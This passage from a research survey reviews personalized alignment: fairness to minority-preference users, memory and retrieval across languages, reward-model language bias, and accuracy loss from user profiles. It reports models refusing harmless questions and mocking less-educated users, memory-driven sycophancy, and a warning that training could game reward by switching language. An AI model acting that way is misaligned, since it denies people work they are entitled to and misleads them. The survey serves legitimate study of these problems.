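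For each comparison, the student learns to match the specialist's margin, which is how far the chosen response's score exceeds the rejected one's. If a minority specialist gives the user's choice a margin of 2, or 88% probability, and the student gives it 0.5, or 62%, training raises the student's margin. This technique is a form of distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce the outputs of others. The full objective mixes it with the ordinary loss:

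PAFO loss = α × ordinary loss + (1 − α) × distillation loss.

In one DSP example, a user who prefers a literary style asks for three things a person needs for a successful job hunt. The user's preferred answer is in rhyme. P-RLHF gave that answer a margin of −3.77, or a 2% chance that the user would choose it, while PAFO gave it a margin of 0.66, or a 66% chance.

The minority specialist's results are the best evidence that these users' histories were long enough. On Personal-LLM, the extra training raised its accuracy for the minority from 70.33% to 86.67%. The comparisons came from the same users, and only their influence on training had changed. But a model trained this way could not serve everyone, because its accuracy for the majority fell from 89.29% to 74.47% on Personal-LLM and from 78.40% to 49.41% on DSP.

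The combined model raised accuracy on Personal-LLM to 75.00% for the minority and 91.06% for the majority. It achieved a little under a third of the specialist's gain for the minority and avoided the loss for the majority. Zhao and colleagues write that PAFO "breaks the dependency" between accuracy and popularity. This overstates the result, because accuracy on Personal-LLM was still about four points lower where the support rate was ten points lower.

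Reweighting, a much simpler remedy that multiplies the loss on minority comparisons by a fixed factor, came close to PAFO on Personal-LLM, with 73.33% accuracy for the minority and 90.12% for the majority. Of the 300 test comparisons from the 15 minority users, PAFO predicted 225 correctly and reweighting 220, a difference that chance could easily produce. PAFO's advantage is more convincing on DSP, where majority accuracy was about two points lower with reweighting than with P-RLHF, but no lower with PAFO.

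Zhao and colleagues tried only mild reweighting, with factors of 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3. A factor of 1.3 raises the minority's share of the total weight from 15% to just under 19%, while giving both groups equal total weight would take a factor of 5.7. From the factors that reduced inequality, they then chose the one that worked best for the majority. Stronger reweighting might have helped the minority more but harmed other users more.

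A separate model for each group would avoid the compromise if the system knew each user's group. Zhao and colleagues reject this option because a deployed system usually doesn't have that information. In their experiment, though, the test users were the same people as the training users, so the system could have stored each person's group. The argument for a single model is stronger for newcomers, but P-RLHF also has no personal vector for a newcomer, so it uses a generic one.

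### Learning a better starting point

*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives each user personal weights rather than sorting users into groups. Its method, Meta Reward Modeling, uses these weights to combine a few shared base reward functions, as LoRe does. Two functions were enough in the paper's tests. Everyone begins with the same weights, which the system moves one step in the direction that better predicts a few of the user's comparisons. Training looks for starting weights and base functions that make this single step work well. It adapts to each training user with 10% of that person's data, measures the loss on the other 90%, and uses the result to improve the starting weights and base functions. The starting weights act as a prior, and taking only one step keeps a newcomer fairly close to it.

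The method also gives more influence to users it serves badly. After the step, it multiplies each user's loss by sigmoid((loss − threshold) / 0.5). The multiplier is 0.73 for a user whose loss is 0.5 above the threshold and 0.27 for one whose loss is 0.5 below it. This requires no information about who belongs to a minority. But a high loss can mean either that a user has rare tastes or that the user's choices are inconsistent, and giving inconsistent choices extra weight mainly trains the model on noise.

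Cai and colleagues tested Meta Reward Modeling on PRISM, a collection of conversations and ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries. They kept the 1,287 people with at least six conversations and used half of each person's data for testing. One shared model predicted 64.4% of choices correctly. The other personalized methods scored between 61.5% and 64.4%, so none did better. Meta Reward Modeling reached 64.9% when built on the same pretrained reward model as most of the other methods, and 65.3% with a newer one.

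Bose and colleagues had reported a much larger benefit on the same dataset, with 71.0% for LoRe and 62.5% for a shared model. In the newer comparison, LoRe scored 63.0%, slightly below that comparison's own shared model. Because the results disagree even though the two papers kept almost the same number of people and split them similarly, it is unclear how much anyone on PRISM gains from these methods.

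### Are the worst-served users really served worse?

Cai and colleagues also reported that even with Meta Reward Modeling, the lowest-scoring tenth of users averaged 37.9% accuracy on PRISM, well below the 50% expected from guessing. The lowest scores in any group are partly bad luck, and luck matters a great deal when each person has only a few test comparisons. This result may therefore not show the same thing as GPO's result for simulated minority users, although the two look similar.

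Suppose the model has exactly the same true accuracy, 65%, for every user, and each user has ten test comparisons. About 9.5% of users would then see the model get four or fewer right by chance. The lowest scores would look like this:

| Users with the lowest scores | Measured on PRISM (%) | Expected from chance alone (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest tenth | 37.9 | 37.4 |
| Lowest fifth | 43.4 | 43.7 |
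| Lowest half | 52.8 | 52.8 |

With ten comparisons per user, a model that served everyone equally well would produce almost exactly the measured figures. Cai and colleagues averaged over 20 random splits, but that does not remove this effect, because different users score lowest by chance in each split.

The real number of comparisons per user is probably between ten and 25. Users had about six conversations on average, half of them for testing, and Kirk and colleagues put the average PRISM conversation at 3.4 turns. One comparison per turn would give each user about ten. But people rated up to four responses in the opening turn, which can form six pairs, and two in each later turn. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025), the paper on one of the compared methods, uses every possible pair in its own PRISM test set. Counting this way would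 give each user about 25.

If each user had 25 independent comparisons, chance alone would put the lowest tenth of users near 48%, and a measured 37.9% would be evidence of real differences. But pairs from the same turn are not independent, because a model that misjudges a person's favourite among four responses can get three pairs wrong at once. Bose and colleagues mention only about four examples per user in a similar setup, apparently counting training data. With four test comparisons per user, chance would put the lowest tenth near 21%, so Cai and colleagues must have used more.

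The 37.9% figure therefore doesn't establish either that the model serves a tenth of PRISM users worse than a coin toss or that it serves everyone equally well. A fairer test would use half of each person's test comparisons to find the lowest tenth and the other half to measure their accuracy. Any remaining shortfall would be real, though it could come from inconsistent choices or rare tastes.

The figure is more useful for comparing versions of a method on the same data. Without the extra weight on badly served users, the lowest tenth scored 37.5%, a difference of 0.4 points, which is smaller than the 1.3-point variation between random splits. Without the learned starting weights, they scored 35.9%. The learned starting weights seem to have helped more than the extra weight on badly served users.

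Luck matters much less in the second dataset, in which 40 people each compared thousands of pairs of Reddit post summaries. With roughly 1,900 test comparisons per person, chance alone would put the lowest tenth only about two points below the average. Cai and colleagues found sharp drops for the hardest users in this dataset too, and these must largely reflect real differences, although the lowest tenth is only four people.

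### Whether minorities gain at no cost to others

In practice, users share most of a model's parameters, and PAFO's minority specialists show how much the majority can lose when training favours someone else. Gârbacea's claim that personalization helps minorities without harming the majority would be plausible if each user had a completely separate model, because improving one person's answers would then leave everyone else's unchanged.

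Zhao and colleagues' results support the claim for some methods and contradict it for others. Compared with the shared model on Personal-LLM, P-RLHF scored 14 points higher for the minority and one point higher for the majority. GPO scored one point higher for the majority but 23 points lower for the minority, the opposite of what Gârbacea describes. VPL scored lower for both groups. Personalization can therefore help minorities with little or no loss to the majority, but not every method does.

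Gârbacea's own evidence is an average improvement of 15–30% on LaMP, a benchmark for personalized text tasks. This does not show whether users with rare preferences benefit, because the average could rise while results for a minority got worse. Gârbacea argues similarly that high overall satisfaction with today's models can hide poor service for people with minority preferences.

A model can score well on average by serving common needs and still fail people whose needs are unusual. For each question in *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) generated one answer that met a particular user's stated needs and another that deliberately ignored them. Without any information about the user, Gemini-3-Flash picked the right answer 75.94% of the time in one of three subject areas. Ma and colleagues attribute this to an overlap between personal needs and what most people want. The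 rejected answers were also rated somewhat lower for general helpfulness, which may have made them easier to spot.

*Beyond a Global Norm* (Diaconescu, Slănină et al., 2026) estimated how sensitive PRISM participants were to six kinds of toxic text and tested seven ways of adjusting a model to each person's sensitivities. On average, every method brought the toxicity of the model's answers closer to that of responses users had preferred, by 28% to 47%. The method with the largest average gain was among the least personal, because it mostly made the text milder for everyone. Results varied between demographic groups, and in one case the adjustment made the fit worse.

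The choice of personalization method may matter most where people disagree. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on three datasets and found that their performance differed by up to 36% when users strongly disagreed. It also found that personalization could make a model's behaviour up to 20% less safe, which would not show up in a measure of whether users get what they prefer.

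Most of these studies measure how well a model predicts choices, but better predictions may not lead to better answers. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (2025) argues that a reward model's accuracy doesn't reliably predict how well it steers a language model as it writes. Ma and colleagues found that accuracy on their own benchmark tracked the quality of the resulting answers better than accuracy on earlier benchmarks did. The papers on PAFO and Meta Reward Modeling test only how well each method predicts choices, so they don't show whether either one improves answers.

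Kirk and colleagues tested finished answers on real people. Their 530 participants had all contributed to PRISM two years earlier, so the researchers could train one model on everyone's ratings and another that also learned a vector for each person, using the same approach as P-RLHF. Participants saw one answer from each of four models without knowing which model wrote which. They chose the individually trained model 31.8% of the time and the one trained on pooled ratings 28.5%. An untuned model got 22.0%, and one with a description of the user in its prompt got 17.7%, partly because its answers were shorter. Most of the benefit came from learning what this varied group liked in general, and individual data added only about three percentage points. That gain is an average, so it could combine a large gain for a few participants with unusual tastes and almost none for the rest.

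## Users who write in other languages

A shopkeeper in Addis Ababa who chats with an assistant every day in Amharic may get worse answers because of his language, even though he has a long history and ordinary preferences. Amharic is a low-resource language, meaning it has little text available for training models. The model may be weaker in Amharic with or without memory. It may also gain less from a history in Amharic than from the same history in English, and only that difference comes from personalization.

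If the gain is the rise in alignment quality when the assistant uses a person's history, the two parts add up:

gap with personalization = gap without personalization + (gain in English − gain in Amharic).

In the invented scores from the first section, both regular users gained ten points, so the Amharic speaker's whole 12-point gap was general. If his history had raised his score only from 58 to 62, the gap would be 18 points, and personalization would account for six of them. Personalization can also narrow the gap, because a default that suits Amharic speakers badly leaves more for personal data to correct.

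A model's factual recall can vary with the language of the question. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) measured how often a model answered factual questions correctly in 12 languages. Accuracy was 44.5% in English, 47.4% in German, 29.9% in Korean and 29.7% in Hindi. These questions involved no user history, so turning memory off would not have narrowed the differences.

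### A fact in Amharic and a request in English

In March the shopkeeper mentions in Amharic that his storeroom holds at most 40 sacks of rice. In June he asks, in English, for an email ordering rice from a supplier in Dubai. A good draft would keep the order to 40 sacks or split the delivery. To write it, the assistant must have recorded the storage limit, then find it again and apply it. The table gives an invented probability for each step, assuming the earlier steps succeeded.

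| Step | Fact and request in English | Fact and request in Amharic | Fact in Amharic, request in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records the fact correctly | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Retrieves it for the request | 95% | 90% | 70% |
| Applies it in the draft | 95% | 90% | 90% |
| All three | 88% | 73% | 57% |

Moderate losses multiply, so if using the fact improves the draft by ten points, the average gain is 8.8 points in the first case, 7.3 in the second and 5.7 in the third. A bilingual user can therefore gain less from memory than someone who uses only the weaker language.

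To record the fact, the model must identify a passing remark as describing a lasting limit. This is harder if he mixes Amharic and English in one sentence. *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (2026) tested question answering on 16 mixed-language variants and found persistent difficulties with reasoning. If the model records the fact incorrectly, every later request may draw on the faulty note. Users can correct such notes only if they can read them, and Google officially offers its screen for correcting them only in English.

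The system can store the note in Amharic or translate it into English. An English note is easier to match with the June request, but it may be less useful for his Amharic requests. In *MLAIRE*, Jang, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a question and a passage that contained the answer. When the question was in another language and the passage was in English, the model was substantially less accurate, and less likely to reply in the user's language, than when the passage was in the question's language. The two passages had the same meaning, so the language mismatch caused the difference.

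*Wontopos Tablet 2* (Kim, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a test of photo memory. Adding English captions to stored photographs lowered retrieval by an average of 11.4 percentage points for requests in the 13 languages other than English. Even without captions, the right photo appeared among the first five results for only 53.0% of Swahili requests and 64.0% of Telugu requests, compared with an average of 91.4% across all 14 languages. Wontopos sells the product, but these results are unfavorable to it.

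Keeping a copy in each language avoids the choice, but the copies can come to disagree. Suppose the shopkeeper extends the storeroom and mentions, in English, that it now holds 60 sacks. If the system updates only the English copy, the Amharic copy still lists 40. In *Where's Waldo?*, Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of conflict by giving eight models a Wikipedia article in French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali and an English one that stated a different version of the same fact. The models tended to follow the article in the language of the question. The shopkeeper might then get 60 when he asks in English and 40 when he asks in Amharic.

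When only one of the two articles contained the fact, the language of the question mattered less. Closed models such as GPT-5.5 showed little or no difference. Three open models with eight billion parameters recovered the fact 12 to 18 points less often when the question was in English and the fact was in the other language. Aya Expanse, which its developers trained specifically for multilingual use, had the largest gap. A strong model can probably use the Amharic note about the storeroom if the search step supplies it.

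### Searching across languages

Most memory searches use an embedding model, which turns each text into a vector so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Ideally, the Amharic note about the storeroom would lie close to the English request for a rice order. However, *Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion* (2026) found that matching generally weakens when the request and the document are in different languages. English documents were an exception, and matching weakened less for closely related languages such as Spanish and Italian than for Korean, Japanese and Chinese.

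A second model often reranks the results before the assistant receives them. *All Languages Matter* (2026) found that such rerankers favour documents in English and in the language of the request. With one popular reranker, these documents made up around 60% of the candidates. The shopkeeper's June request is in English, so his Amharic note is at a disadvantage on both counts.

Jang and colleagues compared 33 retrievers on collections that contained the same passages in several languages. Retrievers that were better at finding the right content, whatever its language, tended to be worse at ranking the version in the user's language first. On a set with 12 languages, one retriever scored 95 out of 100 for finding the right content but ranked the user's language first among the translations only 52% of the time. Another almost always ranked the user's language first but scored 70 for content.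 The first would suit a memory that holds each fact in one language, because the second has an advantage only where the memory keeps a copy in every language the person uses.

Shah, Beniwal and Singh (2026), in *One Instruction Does Not Fit All*, tested a task closer to personalization. GPT-4o-mini wrote 50,000 pairs in English, each containing a short description of a user and a request that user might make, and a translation model translated them into 12 Indian languages. Embedding models then had to match each description to its request. The best model ranked the correct request first 27.4% of the time when both were in the same language and 20.7% when the languages differed, a relative drop of about a quarter. The drop was larger between languages with different scripts.

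Accuracy also varied by language when each was tested separately. With BGE-M3, a model that covers all 12 languages, it was 23.4% in Hindi, 19.3% in Odia and 19.1% in Assamese. The scores look low partly because only one request counted as correct, even if others would have suited the person. The differences between languages are more informative than the scores themselves, although machine translation may also have been worse for Odia and Assamese.

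### Tone and tailoring

A note can preserve a fact but lose how someone talks. Amharic has a polite form of "you" and English does not, so an English summary of the shopkeeper's chats may not show whom he addresses formally. Adding "native Amharic speaker" to his profile would not necessarily restore that information.

Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, tested whether asking a model in English to answer "as a native speaker" of another language produces the same kind of answer as asking it in that language. Eight models answered 600 questions about work, friends, relationships and family in each of 12 languages other than English, and the researchers translated the answers into English. The models also answered the original English questions in the role of a native speaker of each language. The role-played answers were less formal, less concrete and less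 attentive to the other person's feelings than the translated ones. When the models had to choose a course of action, they were also more likely to recommend confrontation when playing the role.

One question was about a boyfriend who responds to criticism with "I didn't mean to". GPT-5.5's answer in Korean suggested telling him that the feedback was meant to help the relationship. When it answered in English as a Korean speaker, it told him to stop defending himself and take responsibility. Won and Hu did not compare either kind of answer with advice from real Korean speakers, so the study shows that the two methods produce different answers but not which one serves Korean speakers better.

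Macko (2026) measured how well models tailor text in ten languages in *Evaluation of Multilingual LLMs Personalized Text Generation Capabilities*. Sixteen open models wrote 17,280 social-media texts about disputed claims, each aimed at a group such as European conservatives or a platform such as Telegram. Three other models rated the tailoring from 0 to 3. The average rating was 1.52 in English, 0.99 in German and 0.60 in Estonian. Each of the 16 models scored higher in English than its average across all ten languages.

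Much of this difference may come from the general gap. The raters found noise, such as redundant material, in 34% of the Estonian texts and 2% of the English ones, and many texts were not in the requested language. Gemma-3-27B offers a cleaner comparison because it almost always used the right language and produced little noise. It still scored lower in Estonian (1.91) than in English (2.50). Mistral-Nemo came close to Gemma in English, with 2.31, but scored only 0.32 in Estonian, so a model's English score is a poor guide to its performance in other languages. The models wrote for a named audience and did not use anyone's past chats, so the scores don't measure how much a personal history would have helped.

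### Reward models outside English

Errors in a reward model's scores carry over into the answers that users get. *mR3* (2025) reports that reward models still perform worse outside English and suggests that the cause is a shortage of reasoning data in low-resource languages. These models give high scores to text in such languages.

In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) had four reward models and four general language models score the same responses in 23 languages, using professional translations. Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic versions tended to get high scores, while English, French and Italian versions got low ones. For the reward models, languages with a smaller share of web text tended to have higher average scores (rank correlation −0.81). Scores were higher where the models were more uncertain, although uncertainty did not fully explain the differences between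 languages.

The usual test of a reward model doesn't detect this, because it checks only whether the better of two responses gets the higher score, and raising both scores equally leaves their order unchanged. One reward model picked the better response 93% of the time in English and 87% in Ukrainian. With a single cut-off for all languages, however, it accepted 23% of the English responses and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. For the question "Why does free speech lead to hate speech?", an answer that accepted the premise instead of challenging it scored −4.51 in English and 3.57 in Ukrainian, so the shared cut-off blocked the English answer and let the Ukrainian one through.

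The shift would matter for the shopkeeper if the system compared an Amharic draft with an English one, or filtered both for safety with the same cut-off, but not if it compared two Amharic drafts. Zhou and colleagues also warn that a model in training could learn to raise its score just by changing language.

Bilingual users can also complicate the training data. Someone may ask in French, receive one answer in French and another in English, and choose the English one because its content is better. *CroCo* (2026) trained a model on pairs in which the prompt was in the language of the rejected answer instead of the chosen one. Results worsened in six of seven languages, by up to 4.7 points in French. These experiments concern general quality, but a personalized reward model must also learn one person's stances, and it may learn less from each Amharic comparison if it interprets the responses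 less accurately.

The scoring bias also affects how to read Macko's results. One of the three raters, Aya Expanse 32B, was among the models Zhou and colleagues tested. If the raters scored Estonian too highly, the true gap in tailoring is wider than the measured one.

### A memory test in Russian and English

*RUMBA* (Shevtsova, Glebkina and colleagues, 2026) tests the whole process, from past chats to finished answer. The benchmark has 85 long conversations in Russian, each spread over 12 to 85 days, and 1,543 questions about them. People wrote the user's side, and the Russian model GigaChat replied. The questions cover things like what a user likes about her job, which of two events came first, or a detail the user has since asked the assistant to forget. The benchmark also has an English version of the conversations and questions.

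Some models received the full conversation, about 340,000 characters on average. The memory systems instead stored the conversation, retrieved ten items for each question and passed them to GPT-4.1-mini, which wrote the answer. A judge model marked every answer right or wrong. A second measure counted how many words the answer shared with the reference answer.

| System | Accuracy in Russian (%) | Accuracy in English (%) | Word overlap in Russian | Word overlap in English |
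|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, full conversation | 83.6 | 84.0 | 40.4 | 40.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, full conversation | 78.6 | 82.0 | 43.0 | 41.0 |
| memOS | 66.8 | 70.0 | 38.3 | 42.6 |
| Simple retrieval | 68.9 | 65.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 |
| cortex | 68.2 | 55.8 | 36.3 | 34.3 |

Most of these questions can't be answered without the user's history, so accuracy almost directly measures how much a system gains from it. GPT-5.4 gained almost the same amount in both languages. Claude's accuracy was 3.4 points lower in Russian, a larger gap than sampling error would usually produce, but its word overlap was higher in Russian. Whether a question drew on one session or several made a difference of 21 to 23 points, far more than language did.

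Small differences between the languages are hard to interpret because a different model judged each one. POLLUX, a model trained to evaluate Russian text, judged the Russian answers, and DeepSeek-R1 judged the English answers. One of them may be stricter than the other. Using a single judge would not have fully solved the problem, because the same model can score the same content differently in different languages.

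The memory systems in the table also used different embedding models, FRIDA for Russian and Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B for English, so a better score may reflect a better embedding model. The English conversations are machine translations. People checked all the questions, answers and sessions that contained the evidence, but only about a tenth of the conversations in full. Translation could make the text harder by making it less natural, or easier by correcting typing errors in the original.

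Cortex scored 12.4 points higher in Russian than in English, a gap too large to dismiss on these grounds. It was level with simple retrieval in Russian but almost ten points behind in English. Both systems had the same judge and embedding model within each language, so a stricter English judge would have lowered both scores. Cortex also had higher word overlap in Russian, even though Russian word endings make exact matches rarer. Simple retrieval stores the original messages, whereas cortex has a language model process them first, and that step may have worked poorly on the translated text. Simple retrieval also appeared to do better in Russian, but this is less certain because its word overlap was higher in English.

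RUMBA shows that memory can work as well in other languages as in English, at least in a language with as much written material as Russian. It is weaker evidence for languages with less, such as Amharic. It also doesn't test requests like the shopkeeper's in June, because each language had its own memory store and the questions were always in the language of the conversation.

### Which language people choose

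Many people can choose which language their history with an AI is in. In *Beyond Bilingual*, Bush, Minnaar and colleagues (2026) studied 42 university students in Curaçao and Aruba, where daily life involves Dutch, English, Spanish and a Creole language called Papiamentu or Papiamento. Most of the students preferred the Creole with family (73.8%), Dutch at university (59.5%) and English with AI (66.7%). English was not the most common choice with friends either.

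Before answering these questions, the students had two five-minute chats with a chatbot in any language they chose, one about their studies and one about local food and culture. English dominated both chats, but the combined share of messages in the Creole and Spanish rose from 15% in the first to 24% in the second. Among the 18 students who talked to GPT-5.5, that share rose from 3% to 22%, while among the 24 who talked to Llama 4 Maverick it stayed at about 24%. The researchers did not assign the models at random, so differences between the two groups of students may explain this.

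The chatbot always opened in English, which probably led students to use English more. Students may also have expected it to handle Papiamento, a creole, poorly, and sometimes it did. In one chat, a student wrote in Papiamento, the chatbot answered in Spanish, and the student replied in English, "Speak Papiamentu!"

Students mostly switched languages between messages, and only 1.6% to 3.2% of messages contained more than one language. Mixing languages within a message is more common in other settings, and it makes search results worse. In *Code-Switching Information Retrieval*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) rewrote English search requests to mix English with Chinese or Japanese, and left the English documents unchanged. With English–Chinese requests on a collection of arguments, the ranking score of e5-large-v2, a retriever built mainly for English, fell from 42.5 to 22.9. The score of Qwen3-Embedding-8B,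 a much stronger multilingual retriever, fell from 75.8 to 68.6.

The average score of e5-large-v2 across 11 tasks, including classification and clustering, fell 27% when the researchers mixed in Chinese. Multilingual training reduced the losses but did not remove them. An assistant that searches memory with the user's own words could therefore miss a relevant note because of one phrase from another language, even if the note is entirely in English.

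The larger problem for the students in Curaçao and Aruba may be that their histories contain little about their families. If they use assistants as they say they do, most of their stored chats will be in English, while much of their family life takes place in the Creole. An assistant could learn a student's career plans in detail but very little about the grandmother she cooks for. When she does mention her grandmother, she may do so in the Creole, the language from which the system extracts and retrieves information least well. More practice with AI might not correct this imbalance, because the students who were more familiar with AI switched languages less often.

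## When a longer history makes answers worse

More history usually makes an answer fit the user better, but it can also make the answer less accurate. A history can reveal where a person comes from, how much schooling she has had and what she believes, and a model may give worse answers because of these details. An assistant with little information about a student's family, for example, has less material for stereotypes. Some studies find a larger loss of accuracy for people with less education or money.

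### Biographies in front of factual questions

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested whether a few sentences about a user change the accuracy of factual answers. They compared results on multiple-choice questions with and without a short biography in front. The questions were 1,000 science exam questions from the SciQ dataset and the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, which target common misconceptions.

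One study tested three models with and without a biography of the user. One biography described a neuroscientist from Boston with a Harvard doctorate. In another, Alexei, who had little schooling in his Russian village and repairs old cars, describes himself in broken English. On TruthfulQA, all three models scored significantly lower for less educated users and for non-native speakers than with no biography. On SciQ, the drop was clear only for Claude Opus.

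To isolate the effect of education, the researchers also wrote pairs of biographies with the same hobbies and very similar wording:

| Accuracy (%) | Claude Opus, SciQ | Claude Opus, TruthfulQA | GPT-4, SciQ | GPT-4, TruthfulQA | Llama 3 8B, SciQ | Llama 3 8B, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No biography | 95.6 | 78.2 | 96.2 | 81.0 | 88.7 | 44.1 |
| American, more educated | 94.1 | 76.5 | 95.4 | 79.9 | 67.4 | 48.5 |
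| Iranian, more educated | 94.8 | 77.4 | 96.0 | 80.4 | 77.0 | 48.4 |
| American, less educated | 91.7 | 74.1 | 96.2 | 79.1 | 74.3 | 45.7 |
| Iranian, less educated | 69.3 | 66.2 | 95.4 | 80.2 | 66.0 | 50.1 |

Claude lost 26 points on SciQ for the less educated Iranian, but only four for the less educated American and one for the more educated Iranian, so nationality and education together lowered its score far more than either alone. GPT-4's scores hardly changed with these biographies, although with another set it lost two to three points on SciQ for less educated users from the United States, Iran and China. Llama lost more on SciQ for the more educated American than for the less educated one, and its TruthfulQA score rose with every biography in the table. Adding a biography seems to have affected Llama's scores more than which person it described.

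Claude's refusals followed the same pattern as its accuracy. It refused 3.61% of the questions when given no biography, between 3.0% and 3.8% for Americans and more educated foreigners, and 10.9% for less educated foreign users. It would not tell Alexei which type of bomb releases more of its energy as heat, but it answered "nuclear" when asked without a biography. Refusals counted as missed questions, so withheld answers explain part of Claude's lower accuracy. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 43.74% of those to less educated users, compared with under 1% for more educated users.

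In some of these replies, Claude seems to have mistaken the user's biography for a role to play. Asked how to beat inflation, it replied, "In my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters". The prompt gave the biography and the question together, with no label between them. A memory system that labels a profile as information about the user might avoid this error.

Language models wrote many of the study's biographies, which caricature the people they describe, and all the questions were in English. Real users also rarely introduce themselves before asking a science question. The results are good evidence that one leading model of 2024 treated some users much worse, but weaker evidence that language models in general do so.

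### Refusals, writing and code in later models

*No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) measured how often models refused harmless requests when the prompt contained a persona. Newer model families generally refused less than older ones, although Google's Gemma models refused more. Personas still changed the refusal rate, especially for some groups defined by race, gender or religion, but the choice of model and the type of task affected it more.

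In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) studied the effect of the user's English rather than a profile. They made 190,911 versions of about 174,000 real requests for writing help, varying the fluency, and collected answers from 34 open models. The least fluent requests got substantially worse answers than the most fluent ones. The answers mirrored the vocabulary and rhetorical quality of the requests, but not their spelling mistakes. A memory that keeps old messages word for word might therefore carry a user's weaker English into later answers, although the experiment varied only the current request.

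Personal details can also appear in responses where they have no obvious use. In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026), prompts for code included demographic cues about the user, and 34.2% of the responses referred to the user's nationality. Such a reference doesn't by itself make the code worse. These later results concern refusals, writing and code, so they don't show how often a current model would give Alexei a wrong answer about science.

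### Profiles and emotional understanding

In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested models' accuracy with user profiles placed in the instructions a model receives before the conversation, where assistants often put memory. They wrote an advantaged and a disadvantaged version of each of 30 personas. For example, the advantaged version of one historian is a white man with an endowed chair and inherited wealth, and the disadvantaged version is a Black woman who teaches at three community colleges and rents a basement flat with mould.

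Fifteen models then answered questions about other people's feelings. In one question, Kevin unexpectedly learns that he will get a promotion, and the correct answer is joy no matter who asks. Human annotators checked whether the answers might reasonably depend on the asker's background, and the researchers removed nine of the 42 questions for that reason.

| Accuracy (%) | No profile | Advantaged profile | Disadvantaged profile |
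|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9 | 80.1 | 77.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.9 | 81.6 | 76.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 78.6 | 76.0 | 70.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 63.6 | 69.9 | 69.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6 | 58.7 | 65.6 |
| Average of all 15 models | 73.3 | 69.7 | 68.8 |

Six models did significantly better with advantaged profiles, and one, Qwen2.5 7B, did better with disadvantaged ones. But on average, adding a profile lowered scores by 3.6 points for advantaged users and 4.4 for disadvantaged users, so most of the loss was common to both groups. The gap between the groups averaged less than one point, though it was about five points for DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Maverick. The test had only 33 questions, each worth about three points, so the size of these effects could change with a different test.

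Part of the loss may come from adding any text to the prompt. When Fang and colleagues put an unrelated conversation before each question, the accuracy of Claude 3.5 Haiku fell from 69.1% to 43.6%. Adding a profile instead lowered it only to between 67% and 68%. Most of a long history is irrelevant to any one question, so a system that puts too much of it into the prompt could make answers worse for users of every background.

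The researchers also tried adding single facts, such as a very low income, a disability or having dropped out of high school, and none made a significant difference. Two of the three models in this test had shown no significant gap between advantaged and disadvantaged users with the full profiles either, so this is only weak evidence that the bias requires a detailed profile. Results for religion, gender and age also varied in direction. Mistral Large V2 scored about six points lower with Muslim profiles than with Christian ones, for example, while most other models showed smaller differences or none.

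### Memory and agreement with the user

A history also records opinions, and models tend to agree with users even when the users are wrong, a tendency called sycophancy. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) measured it with real histories from 38 American students, who each made an average of 90 ordinary requests to a chatbot over two weeks. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from posts by people an online community had judged to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

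A memory profile condensed from a student's chats raised the share of sycophantic answers by about 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro (from 30% without any history), 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 (from 36%) and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini (from 73%). The full chats raised it by only 12, 2 and 4 points, respectively. The profile came with an instruction to personalize the answer, which may explain part of the difference. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change with either the profile or the full chats.

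Unrelated synthetic chats raised sycophancy in Gemini by nine points, almost as much as a student's own chats did, so extra text alone may explain much of the effect of the students' own chats. The students' gender and political views made no significant difference, but 38 people are too few to rule one out. The study also did not compare short histories with long ones.

The result was different for political explanations. Students rated how closely each explanation reflected their own views, and a history raised the ratings only when the model had inferred those views correctly. A newcomer would be less likely to get a slanted explanation because the model has little basis for guessing her politics.

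Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, generated conversations in which a simulated user expressed a misconception, then asked the model a question for which that misconception favoured a wrong answer. They counted how often a model that was right without any history switched to the user's wrong answer. GPT-5.2 switched on 5.7% of moral questions when given the full conversation, and on 41.2% when given notes from Mem0, a commercial memory system. The effect was much smaller on science and medicine questions, where the rate rose from 1.1% to 3.5%.

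The step that condenses chats into notes appears to cause much of this increase, because it can keep the user's claim and drop the assistant's correction. When the assistant had argued against the misconception in the earlier conversation, Mem0's rate on moral questions was still 42.1%. When the user had also admitted the mistake, it fell to 6.9%.

Even a short history can cause this harm. On the moral questions, Mem0 supplied an average of 1.3 notes, or about 47 tokens, so one mistaken remark in a newcomer's first chat could be enough to cause it.

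Correct beliefs had the opposite effect. When memory contained one, models corrected their answers to 72% to 87% of the moral questions they had initially got wrong, and to 38% to 43% of the science questions. Memory pulls answers towards what the user already believes, so it could help people who know a subject well and harm people who don't. Two users with equally long histories could therefore get answers that differ greatly in accuracy.

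### Better fit with lower accuracy

Suppose the nurse in Bologna uses the assistant for a year. Her next letter to the landlord can mention earlier repairs and use the simple Italian she prefers. But if she once told the assistant the wrong notice period for a landlord's visit, the letter may repeat that error. It would then suit her better than her first letter did but be less accurate.

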